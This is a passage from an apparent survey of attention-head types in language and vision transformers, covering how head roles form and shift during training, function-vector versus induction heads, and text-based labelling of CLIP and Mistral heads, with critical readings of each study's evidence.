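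| Syntactic attention | Loss | GLUE average | BLiMP accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that BERT needs syntactic attention to develop grammatical ability, though they add that it eventually finds other ways to represent some grammar. That qualification deserves more weight than the main conclusion. Guessing would score 0.5 on BLiMP, so the model trained with syntactic attention suppressed kept about 70% of normally trained BERT's advantage over chance. Promoting syntactic attention did not improve grammar. Grammatically related words are also often neighbors, so penalizing attention between them may discourage local attention, which BERT needs for much else.

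Briefly suppressing syntactic attention slightly improved the model, although the improvement was no longer significant after longer training. Chen and colleagues explain this as competition between strategies. When they suppressed syntactic attention, the loss fell sharply at around 6,000 steps, earlier than usual, which suggests that the model was learning another way to use context. If they lifted the penalty well before that point, syntactic attention still developed, and sooner than normal. If they waited too long, it never rose suddenly. Lifting the penalty during this early drop in the loss produced the worst models.

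Such experiments can show when in training a head's role matters, which ablating a finished model cannot. A role may matter early in training and become unnecessary later, but removing the head would still do damage if other parts of the network had adapted to its output. A head that the finished model can do without may also have been essential for learning something earlier.

### Sixteen heads separating into types

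George Wang (not the Wang of the IOI study), Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, followed every head through the training of a two-layer model without feed-forward networks. They measured each head's local learning coefficient, which is how precisely training has to set the head's weights for the model to keep its current loss, instead of scoring attention patterns.

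Let $V(t)$ be the volume of weight settings near the trained ones whose loss differs from the trained loss by less than $t$. The coefficient measures how fast that volume shrinks when $t$ is halved:

$$\lambda = -\lim_{t \to 0} \log_2 \frac{V(t/2)}{V(t)}$$

Suppose a model has one weight $w$, and moving it away from its trained value of zero raises the loss by $w^2$. The values of $w$ that raise the loss by at most $t$ then span a range of length $2\sqrt{t}$. Halving $t$ divides this length by $\sqrt{2}$, so $\lambda$ is 1/2. If the loss rises by $w^4$ instead, the curve is flatter near zero and $\lambda$ is 1/4. If changing the weight doesn't affect the loss, $\lambda$ is 0. A head with a higher coefficient can therefore vary in fewer ways without raising the loss much, and it takes more information to specify.

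The refined version varies only one head's weights, and it can measure the loss on chosen data, such as code. Nobody can compute the volume for a real model, so the researchers move the weights randomly near their trained values and record the average rise in loss. The method assumes that training has reached a minimum, which is unlikely at most checkpoints. The researchers trust the ranking of the heads more than the estimated values.

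Separately, they classified the heads by their behavior at the end of training:

| Type | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 0.1, 0.4 | Attend to the preceding token |
| Current-token | 0.5 | Attends to its own position |
| Induction | 1.6, 1.7 | Continue repeated sequences |
| Multigram | 0.0, 0.2, 0.3, 0.6, 0.7, 1.0 to 1.5 | Complete common token sequences from the training data, sometimes with gaps |

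The coefficients of different heads followed similar curves at first and then diverged. When the researchers clustered the curves with k-means, the clusters matched the head types. In the second layer, induction heads had lower coefficients than most multigram heads, and multigram heads with higher coefficients had memorized more sequences. This makes sense, because an induction head applies one rule to every repeated sequence, while a multigram head needs separate information for each sequence it memorizes.

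The match is good evidence for the types, since the coefficient uses no information about where a head attends. But it comes from only 16 heads, and the types are loosely defined. "Multigram" includes every head that fits none of the other three. Within that type, the researchers labeled each head by the pattern that explained the largest share of the predictions that worsened most when the head was removed, even if that share was small. Heads 0.7 and 1.5 both count as bracket-matching heads, but in the automatic test, bracket matching explained 98% of the examples for 1.5 and only 23.4% for 0.7. The rest of the evidence for 0.7 came from manual inspection.

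The two induction heads, 1.6 and 1.7, had nearly equal coefficients on ordinary training data, but 1.6's was much higher on code. Ablating 1.6 mostly harmed predictions of repeated sequences with punctuation and special characters. Head 1.6 also formed several thousand steps after 1.7, so the same label covers heads with different histories and partly different uses.

Some heads changed roles during training. At 8,500 steps, the heads that later became previous-token, current-token and induction heads were helping to predict simple multigrams. Head 0.7 also handled different sequences at 8,500 steps than it did later. By 50,000 steps, it seemed to have become a supporting head for 1.5, which closes brackets. To check this, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues ablated the first-layer multigram heads only in the input to 1.5. At the end of training, this increased the loss on nested brackets but had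 little effect on unnested ones. A label that was correct for 0.7 at 8,500 steps could therefore be wrong for the finished model.

### Roles that outlast their heads

Larger models show changes of this kind too. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) studied IOI, the greater-than task and two other tasks in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Each model has 154 public checkpoints spanning 300 billion training tokens. At each checkpoint, an automatic method ranked the links between components by their estimated effect on the task. The researchers kept the smallest circuit that reached 80% of the model's performance, then scored its heads for four known roles.

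Tigges and colleagues found that most models acquired induction heads soon after 2 billion tokens of training, about when Olsson and colleagues had seen them. Name movers appeared between 2 and 8 billion tokens, during or just before the rise in IOI performance. Beyond a certain size, larger models did not learn the tasks any faster. Tigges and colleagues suggest that the heads limit learning speed, since they do not form sooner in larger models.

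After that, performance stayed level, but many head scores changed. A head that performed a role at one checkpoint might later perform it more weakly or stop, and another head could take it over. The total score for successor heads, which continue series such as "11, 12", fell later in training, but the models did not get worse at the greater-than task. As the number of successor heads fell, the remaining ones may have gained influence on the output. Larger models had more stable circuits, but some circuits changed considerably even late in training.

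Tigges and colleagues nevertheless found that the algorithm for IOI stayed the same over training and was similar in models of very different sizes. How strong this conclusion is depends on how much detail the description of the algorithm includes. The description "some heads detect the repeated name and others copy the remaining one" can stay true through many changes that would make a list of 26 heads inaccurate. The researchers also looked for roles that had already been named, so they could have missed a new one.

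In Pythia, as in GPT-2 medium, heads that lower a name's logit can help with IOI instead of hurting it. Pythia's copy suppression heads help because both names already have high logits and the heads mostly suppress the name that occurs more often, which is the wrong answer.

Head roles may be more stable in very small models. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) reports preliminary results for a model with 14 million parameters, in which induction heads kept copying throughout training. Changes to the training data made some of them stronger or weaker but did not change their role, and no other heads became induction heads. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) reports that previous-token heads emerged at roughly the same checkpoints in separate training runs of Pythia-14M that started from different random weights.

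Head roles can form on the same schedule in different training runs, but a head's number within its layer doesn't identify its role from one run to the next. The layer adds up the outputs of its heads, so swapping all the weights of two heads in the same layer doesn't change the model's behavior. Which of them takes on a role depends on chance differences in the starting weights and the order of the training data.

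### Function-vector heads

The best-studied case of heads changing type involves few-shot learning, in which a model infers a task from a handful of examples in its prompt. Suppose a prompt lists "France: Paris, Japan: Tokyo" and ends with "Peru:". Induction heads cannot copy the answer, because "Lima" does not appear in the prompt. Hendel and colleagues (2023) and Todd and colleagues (2024) separately reported that a model represents such a task in a compact vector, which Todd and colleagues called a function vector. Researchers can extract this vector from certain heads and add it to the model's computation on another prompt. The model then performs the task even if that prompt has no useful examples.

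Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared function-vector heads with induction heads in 12 decoders, from 70 million to 7 billion parameters. For the induction score, they used a version of the prefix-matching test with 50 random tokens repeated once. For the function-vector score, they followed Todd and colleagues:

1. They averaged the head's output over prompts for one task, each with ten solved examples. Call this average $\bar{a}$.
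2. They shuffled the answers among the examples, as in "France: Tokyo, Japan: Paris", so that the examples no longer demonstrated the task.
3. They ran the model on the shuffled prompt $\tilde{p}$, replaced the head's output with $\bar{a}$, and measured how much the probability of the right answer $y$ rose.

$$S_{\text{FV}} = P(y \mid \tilde{p},\ a := \bar{a}) - P(y \mid \tilde{p})$$

If the probability of "Lima" rises from 0.05 to 0.20, the head scores 0.15 on that prompt. Its final score is an average over many tasks. As a check, the researchers added up the average outputs of the top-scoring 2% of heads and inserted the sum into the model a third of the way up its layers. In most models, though not in Pythia-2.8b, this recovered most of the accuracy lost to shuffling.

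#### How far the two sets overlap

Yin and Steinhardt took the top 2% of heads on each score. In seven of the 12 models, the two sets shared no heads, and in the other five they overlapped by 5 to 15%. Yin and Steinhardt conclude that the types are mostly distinct. Function-vector heads tend to be in slightly later layers.

The sizes of the sets make this less clear. In a model with 144 heads, the top 2% is about three heads, and two random sets of three would almost never overlap either. In a model with 1,024 heads, the top 2% is about 20 heads, and two random sets of that size would share 0.4 heads on average. An overlap of 5 to 15% in that model is one to three heads, which is more than chance would give. The function-vector heads also ranked at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and the induction heads ranked about as high on the function-vector score. With a cutoff of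 10%, many heads would have had both labels.

#### What ablation did to few-shot accuracy

The researchers ranked the heads by each score, removed the top 1% to 20% using mean ablation, and tested the models on 19 tasks they had not used for scoring. Removing function-vector heads lowered accuracy more than removing induction heads, and the difference was greater in larger models. Removing induction heads still lowered accuracy more than removing random heads.

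Since the scores are correlated, some of that damage could come from heads with both roles. Yin and Steinhardt therefore repeated the test and spared the top 2% of function-vector heads whenever they removed induction heads, and vice versa. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads now did little more harm than removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads still reduced accuracy considerably. Removing either type had similar effects only in the smallest model, which has 70 million parameters.

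Much of the apparent conflict with the earlier claims about induction heads arises because "in-context learning" refers to different abilities, and both types of head matter, but for different ones. When Yin and Steinhardt measured the loss difference between the 50th and 500th tokens, as Olsson and colleagues had, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, though the margin shrank as models grew.

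Crosbie and Shutova, in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, also used few-shot tasks but still found large effects. In Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B, removing a small share of induction heads reduced performance on abstract pattern tasks by up to about 32%, bringing it close to random guessing. Yin and Steinhardt attribute such results to heads that have both roles, which earlier ablations did not separate. This explanation is plausible, but the two studies used different models, and continuing an abstract pattern may depend more on copying than naming a capital does.

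The design of the comparison also favors function-vector heads. Yin and Steinhardt chose these heads for their causal effect on few-shot answers, then tested their effect on few-shot accuracy. They chose induction heads for their attention to random tokens, but that attention need not affect any answer. Using new tasks for the test reduces this advantage but doesn't remove it. It would be fairer to select the induction heads by a causal score as well.

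#### From one role to the other

Yin and Steinhardt scored the heads at eight checkpoints of seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000 (about 2 billion tokens), and function-vector heads appeared around step 16,000 (about 34 billion tokens). Many heads that became function-vector heads had early induction scores comparable to those of dedicated induction heads. Their induction scores then declined as their function-vector scores rose. Heads that ended as induction heads never had high function-vector scores.

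Yin and Steinhardt offer two explanations. The first is that a head that already finds relevant earlier examples is well placed to develop the more effective function-vector mechanism, and then loses the induction mechanism. This doesn't explain the function-vector heads that never had a high induction score. The second is that the heads are polysemantic, meaning that they keep the induction mechanism and add others, so their induction scores fall because their attention becomes more varied. But the researchers note that removing function-vector heads without a significant induction score still does much damage, which would be surprising if the ability depended on a combination of both mechanisms.

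They prefer the first account but call it a conjecture. The direct test would be to remove induction heads during training and see whether function-vector heads still form. The fact that heads switch only from induction to function-vector roles is weaker evidence than it appears. Function-vector scores are low in every head before about step 16,000, so no head could have started with that role and switched to induction early. The score also depends on the rest of the model. A head might write useful information about the task before later layers can turn it into an answer, so its role would seem to begin later than it did.

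### Heads that appear after pretraining

Training usually continues after a model has learned to predict ordinary text. In BERT, fine-tuning changed head scores mostly in the last layers. In *Thinking Sparks!*, Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) studied reasoning models, which write out long solutions before answering. They compared supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate written solutions, with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that rewards answers that do better than the model's other attempts at the same problem.

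Park and colleagues traced circuits every 100 training steps and called a head "emergent" if it belonged to the new circuit but not to the original model's. In Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, fine-tuning added many such heads, mostly in the middle and late layers. About half had appeared by step 100, and most remained to the end. GRPO added fewer. Heads entered and left the circuit throughout training, their number rose and fell with the reward, and the final set overlapped little with the one from fine-tuning. They interpret this as a search that tries out heads and keeps those that raise the reward.

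Fine-tuning also added many heads in Llama-3.2-1B, but in early and middle layers. Where heads emerge therefore depends on the original model as well as the training method.

The term "emergent" may overstate what the method can show. The method includes only the most important links in a circuit, so a slight change can bring in a head that was just below the cutoff. This could explain some of the turnover under GRPO. The researchers also traced the original and retrained models on different text, using the typical opening of each model's own answers, such as "Okay, so I have this problem". Some heads may have entered the circuit because of this difference in style.

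Park and colleagues tested whether the heads matter by setting groups of about five to ten to zero in two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (trained on its solutions). The table gives the percentage of correct answers on three mathematics contests and on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

| Model | Heads removed | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA | AMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | None | 30.0 | 26.6 | 18.6 | 66.2 |
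| 1.5B | Emergent | 26.6 | 16.6 | 17.1 | 59.0 |
| 1.5B | Only in original circuit | 30.0 | 23.3 | 12.1 | 53.0 |
| 1.5B | From a trivia circuit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 7B | None | 40.0 | 43.3 | 35.3 | 81.9 |
| 7B | Emergent | 53.3 | 46.6 | 35.8 | 78.3 |
| 7B | Only in original circuit | 53.3 | 43.3 | 37.3 | 83.1 |
| 7B | From a trivia circuit | 50.0 | 50.0 | 34.3 | 79.5 |

These results give little support to the name "reasoning heads". AIME has 30 problems a year, so the smaller model's drop from 30.0 to 26.6 is a difference of one problem. On GPQA and AMC, removing heads from the original circuit hurt performance more than removing the emergent heads. In the 7B model, removing the emergent heads raised three of the four scores.

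In Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, removing about ten heads that had emerged in fine-tuning cut scores sharply, often to near zero. The model therefore depends on these heads, but removing heads from a trivia circuit had the same effect in the distilled 1.5B model, so a collapse in scores is not evidence that the removed heads have a reasoning role. Changing the strength of heads gave equally ambiguous results. Park and colleagues took heads that had emerged under GRPO and rescaled their output in the original model. Increasing the output by 30% raised the score on MATH, another problem set, from 56 to 60, but halving it raised the score to 63. Post-training clearly changes which heads the tracing method picks out, but the roles of those heads are still an open question.

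### Why heads might specialize one after another

*Specialization of softmax attention heads* (Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová, 2026) gives a mathematical account of how roles could form in stages. In its model, each input has $L$ tokens of noise, one of which also contains a signal. A single attention layer has to find that token and reproduce it. Each head scores a token by its dot product with a learned vector $k_h$, and the layer averages the heads' outputs.

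In the simplest case, the signal combines two directions. The first is always present, and the second has a positive sign in half of the inputs and a negative sign in the rest:

$$\text{signal} = \sqrt{\nu_1}\, k_1^* \pm \sqrt{\nu_2}\, k_2^*$$

All heads first learn the constant direction $k_1^*$, because it helps on every input. They stay nearly identical during this phase. Later they separate along $k_2^*$, with some heads responding more to its positive version and others to its negative one.

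The delay comes from symmetry. Identical heads receive identical updates, so only the small random differences between their starting weights can separate them. If the vectors have $D$ coordinates, these differences begin at a size of about $1/\sqrt{D}$. If they grow at a steady rate $c$, they reach a noticeable size when

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{D}}\, e^{c\tau} \approx 1, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \tau \approx \frac{\log D}{2c}$$

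Sagitova and colleagues prove that the time heads take to specialize grows with $\log D$, while the time they take to learn the constant direction does not grow with $D$. In a simulation with 10,000 coordinates, the first phase began at about time 1 and the heads began to separate at about time 10. When the signal has more directions, the heads learn them one after another, in an order that depends on the signal's structure.

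This explains how a sudden change can follow a long quiet period without any change in the data or training settings. The differences between heads grow all along but are too small to affect the loss until late. It also supports the view that it is easier to predict which roles will form than which heads will take them, since the signal determines the available roles and the random starting weights determine which head gets each one.

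In this theory, heads without a specialized role add noise to the average. Their softmax weights must sum to one, so they still contribute a mixture of irrelevant tokens. Sagitova and colleagues prove that ordinary softmax is generally not optimal for this task, while a version that normalizes all the heads together can be. Many trained models contain heads that seem redundant, and attending to a token with little content, such as SEP, may be one way to limit their noise.

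The model leaves out most of what happens in the Pythia checkpoints. It has one layer, so no head can depend on a head in an earlier layer, and its heads eventually settle into stable roles. It can explain why heads separate, but not why the name-mover role would later shift from one head to another.

### Labels that hold for one checkpoint

A statement such as "5.5 is an induction head" describes one set of weights. GPT-2 small's published weights no longer change, so turnover among heads in Pythia doesn't make this label less accurate. But if a company keeps training a model and monitors or edits particular heads because of their labels, it has to repeat the tests behind those labels after each round of training.

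A claim about roles can stay true for longer than a claim about particular heads. "This model solves IOI with name movers" may remain true after every original name mover has changed, provided other heads have taken over the role. Such a claim needs its own evidence, since stable performance alone doesn't show that the method has stayed the same. It also gives less information about individual heads. A taxonomy based on such claims would classify the steps in a computation, which different heads may perform at different points in training.

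No one knows how quickly head labels become outdated as large models train. In the two-layer model, researchers examined every head at two checkpoints and found that several had changed roles. The Pythia studies followed only a few chosen roles, so they show that heads can change roles but not what share of heads do.

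## Head types in vision and vision-language transformers

The labels "previous-token head" and "syntactic head" do not suit vision transformers, because image tokens do not come in a single order and are not words. Researchers have instead classified heads in these models by how far they attend, the shape of their attention patterns and the meaning of their output. In models that combine images with text, researchers also check whether a head attends to the object that the text describes.

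### How an image becomes tokens

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer, or ViT, which adapts the transformer to images with as few changes as possible. The model cuts an image of $H$ by $W$ pixels into square patches $p$ pixels wide, which gives $N = HW/p^2$ patches. For example, a 224 by 224 image with 16-pixel patches becomes a 14 by 14 grid, or 196 tokens. A learned matrix turns each patch's pixels into a vector, and the model adds another learned vector for the patch's position. A class token at the front works like CLS in BERT, and its final vector represents the whole image. The rest of the model is an ordinary encoder. The three sizes of ViT have 144, 384 and 512 heads.

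The patches enter the model row by row. In a 14-by-14 grid, the patch to the left is one token back, but the patch above is 14 tokens back. A head that always attended to the previous token would find the left neighbor except at the start of a row, where the previous token is the last patch of the row above. A useful positional rule for images therefore has to specify a direction on the grid. The model has to learn the grid's two-dimensional layout during training, because its position vectors initially contain no information about it.

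Syntactic head types have no direct equivalent in vision transformers, because images have no grammar linking one patch to another. The closest thing to a parsed sentence is an image in which people have outlined the objects.

### Local and global heads

Dosovitskiy and colleagues introduced attention distance, which measures how far away a head attends on average. If $u_i$ is the location of patch $i$, the distance for one image is

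$$\text{mean attention distance} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\sum_{j} a_{ij}\,\lVert u_i - u_j \rVert$$

Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021), in *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, averaged this over 5,000 images for each head.

The table applies the formula to three invented heads at a single patch, with 16-pixel patches. Head A gives 60% of its attention to its own patch and 10% to each of the four patches that share an edge with it. Head B attends only to the patch on its left. Head C spreads its attention evenly over its own patch and the eight around it.

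| Head | Mean distance (pixels) | Offset (pixels) | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.4 | 0 | 1.23 |
| B | 16 | 16 | 0 |
| C | 17.2 | 0 | 2.20 |

Heads B and C have almost the same distance, although B attends to one neighbor and C combines nine patches. Two other measures distinguish them. *Inducing Spatial Locality in Vision Transformers through the Training Protocol* (2026) pairs distance with the entropy of the attention weights, which is zero when a head attends to one patch and highest when it spreads its attention evenly. *An Image is Worth More Than 16x16 Patches* (2024), a study of transformers whose tokens are single pixels, also uses the offset, which is how far the center of the attention lies from the attending token. Mean distance is a poor measure of the size of the area a head covers, although the 2024 paper uses it that way. By the formula above, a head that attends to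 one faraway spot has a large distance even if the spot is small.

In the lowest layers of ViTs trained on JFT-300M, a Google collection of about 300 million images, Raghu and colleagues found both local heads, which attend over short distances, and global heads, which attend over long ones. In the highest layers, all the heads were global. When they trained only on ImageNet, which has 1.3 million images, the large models did not develop local heads in the lowest layers and classified images much less accurately. This suggests that local attention helps, but the models trained on less data may be worse for other reasons too.

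They also compared the heads with a ResNet, a convolutional network whose early layers can only combine neighboring pixels. They grouped heads from the ViT's first layer, from the most local to the most global, and measured how similar each group's output was to the ResNet's early layers. The similarity fell steadily as the mean distance grew. So heads with different mean distances do compute different things, but a steady decline fits a continuous scale better than two separate types, and "local" and "global" are best read as the ends of that scale.

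The word "global" also covers very different heads. A head that spreads its attention evenly over a square image has a mean attention distance of about half the image's width, and so does a head that attends to one relevant object at that distance.

### Head behavior under six kinds of training

*Teaching Matters* (Walmer, Suri et al., 2022) compared six models that had the same architecture, with 144 heads each, but were trained differently. Two learned from labels people supplied, one from image categories and the other, CLIP, from captions. DINO and MoCo learned to recognize altered versions of the same image, a method called contrastive learning. MAE and BEiT learned to reconstruct hidden or corrupted parts of an image.

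The researchers averaged each head's attention over 5,000 images. For attention between patches, they first shifted every map so that the attending patch was in the center, because otherwise a head that always attends to its neighbor would produce a blur. The aligned maps showed four kinds of local head:

- Strict local heads attend almost entirely to their own patch.
- Soft local heads attend to a wider area around it.
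- Axial local heads attend along a row, a column or both.
- Offset local heads attend to a nearby spot in a fixed direction, such as directly above.

Offset heads appeared in all six models, each trained in a different way, which shows that they form reliably. Walmer and colleagues argue that ViTs need them, because a symmetrical head can detect that one feature is near another but not which side it is on. The argument is plausible, but researchers would have to remove the heads to establish that a model needs them.

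The models differed most in their later layers:

| Training | Models | Where the class token attends | Distances in the last layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Categories or captions | Supervised ViT, CLIP | Scattered patches, in patterns that repeat across heads and layers | Global only |
| Altered versions of an image | DINO, MoCo | A central blob, usually the main object | Global only |
| Reconstruction | MAE, BEiT | More varied areas | Local and global |

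The blobs are central because photographers tend to put the main object in the middle. The scattered patterns seem to have no spatial meaning, yet the model's features keep improving in the layers where they occur. Walmer and colleagues suggest that the scene analysis is complete by these layers, which compute the final answer. The patterns could also be a counterpart of BERT's attention to SEP, with heads attending to positions that have little effect on their output. Measuring the size of these heads' outputs would help to distinguish the two explanations.

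In all six models, the first layers had more global heads than the layers just after them, and attention distances were lower around layers 3 to 6. Walmer and colleagues note that this differs from Raghu and colleagues' earlier account, in which attention goes from mixed to global. Part of the difference may come from the choice of layers, since Raghu and colleagues illustrated their account with only the two lowest and two highest.

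The six models also learned from different data, so the training objective does not fully account for the differences between them. The evidence that the objective has an effect is the similarity within each pair. MAE and BEiT, for example, both keep local heads in their last layers, which makes sense because their task requires restoring detail in every part of the image.

### Describing CLIP's heads in words

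A head's output is easier to interpret in CLIP because its image and text encoders produce vectors in the same space. Training brings an image's vector close to its caption's vector. *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2023) used this shared space to describe individual heads in words.

CLIP's image vector is the final vector at the class token, multiplied by a projection matrix $W_{\text{proj}}$. It is therefore a sum of contributions from all the layers, and the contribution of head $h$ is

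$$c_h = \sum_j a_j\, x_j W_{OV} W_{\text{proj}}$$

Here $a_j$ is the attention from the class token to position $j$. Each $c_h$ lies in the shared space, so the researchers could compare it with the vector of any phrase. They focused on the last four attention layers because replacing the direct contributions of all earlier attention layers with averages hardly changed the model's accuracy. In ViT-L, the 384-head model, these four layers contain 64 heads.

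Their algorithm, TEXTSPAN, starts from a pool of 3,498 phrases and chooses a short list for each head:

1. It computes the dot product of every phrase's vector with the head's output on many images.
2. It chooses the phrase whose dot products vary the most from image to image.
3. It removes that phrase's direction from the head's outputs and from all other phrases, then repeats the process.

Removing the direction keeps the list from filling up with synonyms. Suppose a head's output has two coordinates and takes the values (3, 1), (3, −1), (−3, 1) and (−3, −1) on four images. The pool contains "red" at (1, 0), "crimson" at (0.9, 0.2) and "round" at (0, 1). Their variances are 9, 7.33 and 1, so the algorithm chooses "red" first. It then removes the first coordinate, which reduces "crimson" to (0, 0.2) and its variance to 0.04. The variance of "round" is still 1, so the algorithm chooses it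 second.

Some of the resulting lists in ViT-L have an obvious theme:

| Head | Three of its top five phrases, shortened | Theme |
|---|---|---|
| 22.8 | The letter V, the letter F, the letter D | Letters |
| 22.1 | Semicircular arch, isosceles triangle, oval | Shapes |
| 21.11 | Arizona desert, Alberta, Rio de Janeiro | Geographical location |
| 23.10 | Six subjects, four people, the number 10 | Counting |
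| 20.10 | A bowl, nostalgic pathways, a laptop | None obvious |

The phrases for the "counting" head mix quantities with names of numbers, so they show that the head's output varies with number, but not that the head does the counting, which earlier layers may have done. Similarly, a "color head" in CLIP is one whose output varies with color. Researchers found a different kind of color head by browsing plots in *AttentionViz* (2023), a tool for visualizing attention. One head in a vision transformer resembled color vision and another resembled colorless vision, which suggests that color or brightness affects where these heads attend.

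#### How many heads fit their label

Gandelsman and colleagues labeled each of the 64 heads with a list of phrases but did not count how many lists have a coherent theme. They acknowledge that some lists lack one and give three possible reasons: the head may have no coherent role, the pool of phrases may lack the right ones, or the head may have a role only in combination with other heads.

*Quantifying and Enabling the Interpretability of CLIP-like Models* (Madasu, Lal and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to counting the heads that fit their labels. The researchers applied TEXTSPAN to the last four layers of six CLIP models. ChatGPT, given five hand-labeled examples, then proposed a label for what the phrases TEXTSPAN found for each head had in common. The researchers checked the phrases themselves and counted the heads for which at least three phrases matched the label.

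In a version of ViT-L trained on the same data as Gandelsman and colleagues' model, the share was 0.562 (36 of 64 heads). Across the six models, it ranged from 0.145 (7 of 48 heads) to 0.562. The threshold of three phrases is lenient, but a poor label from ChatGPT could make a coherent head fail.

Madasu and colleagues conclude that heads in larger CLIP models are more interpretable. Their evidence comes mainly from models trained on public data, where the smaller versions scored 0.145 and 0.166. In OpenAI's CLIP models, size made almost no difference: the large version scored 0.453 and one of the small versions scored 0.437.

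Heads that share a label can also differ. In ViT-L, heads 21.9 and 22.11 are both color heads, but the list for 21.9 includes bright colors such as blue, purple, pink and orange, while the colors listed for 22.11 are mostly muted, including charcoal gray, sepia, and black and white.

#### Removing the location heads

Gandelsman and colleagues used their head labels to correct an error in CLIP. The Waterbirds dataset pastes photographs of waterbirds and landbirds onto backgrounds of water or land. Models tend to classify the bird by its background, so they do badly on landbirds over water and waterbirds over land. The researchers read the phrase lists, marked the heads concerned with location, and replaced those heads' direct contributions with averages. The table gives the percent accuracy for the combination of bird and background with the lowest accuracy.

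| Model | Unchanged | Best of five random sets of ten heads removed | Location heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 45.6 | 52.3 | 57.5 |
| ViT-L | 47.7 | 57.7 | 72.9 |
| ViT-H | 37.2 | 37.0 | 43.3 |

In ViT-L, overall accuracy also rose from 73.1% to 84.2%, and accuracy on waterbirds over water fell by only one point. This is good evidence for the location labels, because the researchers used the phrases to predict the effect of removing the heads. The evidence is less clear in ViT-H, where accuracy on waterbirds over water fell from 69.8% to 62.3%. The random sets also show that part of the gain in the two smaller models doesn't require choosing location heads.

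### Head Pursuit

*Head Pursuit* (Basile, Maiorca and colleagues, 2025) extended this approach to models that generate text. These models have no separate text encoder, so the paper used the rows of the unembedding matrix in place of the phrases. Each row is a direction that stands for a token.

They collected a head's output on many inputs, averaged over the tokens of each one. Their algorithm, a version of matching pursuit, then approximates the outputs as sums of a few token directions. At each step it chooses the token $v$ whose direction $d_v$ best matches what is still unexplained in all the outputs together:

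$$v^* = \arg\max_v \sum_n \left| d_v \cdot r_n \right|$$

Here $r_n$ is the unexplained part of the output on input $n$. The algorithm then recalculates how much of each chosen direction to use and repeats the step.

On trivia questions, the top five tokens for one head of Mistral-7B, a language model, were December, July, April, October and February. For another head they were 9, 1, 3, 7 and "five", and for a third they were British, American, European, German and English. To find the heads for a chosen concept, the researchers ran the algorithm with only the tokens for that concept, such as country names. They then ranked the heads by how much of the variation in each head's output those tokens explained.

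#### Reversing the heads

To test the ranking, Basile and colleagues multiplied the output of the top heads by −1. Reversing eight country heads, less than 1% of the heads in Mistral-7B, noticeably lowered performance on questions with a country as the answer. Performance on other questions fell more gradually as they reversed more heads, and reversing random heads from the same layers had no significant effect. They also reversed heads chosen with the logit lens, which here amounts to direct logit attribution. This lowered performance equally on both kinds of question, so these heads were important but not specific to countries.

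In another test, the researchers looked for heads that promote offensive language. The table gives the number of toxic responses relative to the unmodified model. RTP contains prompts from the web, and TET contains prompts that researchers wrote to provoke toxic answers.

| Prompts | Heads reversed | Head Pursuit | Logit lens | Random (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTP | 8 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 1.02 |
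| RTP | 16 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| RTP | 32 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 1.13 |
| TET | 8 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.97 |
| TET | 16 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| TET | 32 | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.95 |

Head Pursuit did better than the logit lens in five of the six comparisons, though some of the margins are small.

The researchers also tested LLaVA-NeXT-7B, a vision-language model that describes images and answers questions about them. Reversing 16 selected heads seriously reduced accuracy on every image classification task except one about textures, and reversing 32 did so on all six tasks. Tasks with related content shared heads. The heads for handwritten digits overlapped with those for photographed house numbers, and reversing either set also made the model worse at recognizing traffic signs, many of which contain numbers.

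Reversing 16 color heads removed almost all color words from captions, which kept more than 80% of their original quality score. A dachshund "wearing a pink sweater" became a dachshund "wearing a sweater". Multiplying the output of 32 heads by 5 raised the number of color words by more than 60%. Reversing or amplifying the heads for sentiment and for quantity gave similar results.

Reversing a head is a stronger intervention than ablating it. If a head normally raises the logit of "pink" by 1, ablating the head lowers the logit by 1, while reversing it lowers the logit by 2. The disappearance of color words therefore shows that these heads can control the words, but it overstates their share of that control in normal use. Some of the effect also follows from selecting heads whose outputs align with color words. The damage to image classification is more informative, because there the model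 gave wrong answers.

### How the list of words shapes the labels

TEXTSPAN can only return phrases from its pool. Gandelsman and colleagues built the pool by having ChatGPT write general image descriptions, and when they noticed patterns in the results, such as colors or letters, they asked for more descriptions of that kind. Heads with those themes are therefore more likely to get a coherent list of phrases. A head that responded to something the researchers had not thought of would get a mixture of near matches and look incoherent.

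One test of how well the phrases capture the outputs kept only the part of each head's output that lay along its 60 phrases. ViT-L then classified 72.77% of ImageNet images correctly, compared with 75.25% for the full model. Phrases from ChatGPT worked better than common English words or random directions. However, a second, quite different pool of 28,767 phrases about ImageNet's categories did about as well with 60 phrases per head, so high accuracy doesn't show that a particular label is right.

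Basile and colleagues avoid a hand-made pool in their general search by using the model's whole vocabulary, but a single token cannot express a phrase like "photographed from above". Their search for a specific concept still depends on a word list, and they warn that incomplete or noisy keywords can bias the choice of heads. The ranking also produces a top 16 for any list, even if no head specializes in the concept. The toxicity experiment is somewhat reassuring, because reversing the heads also reduced toxic words they had left off the list.

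### Localization heads

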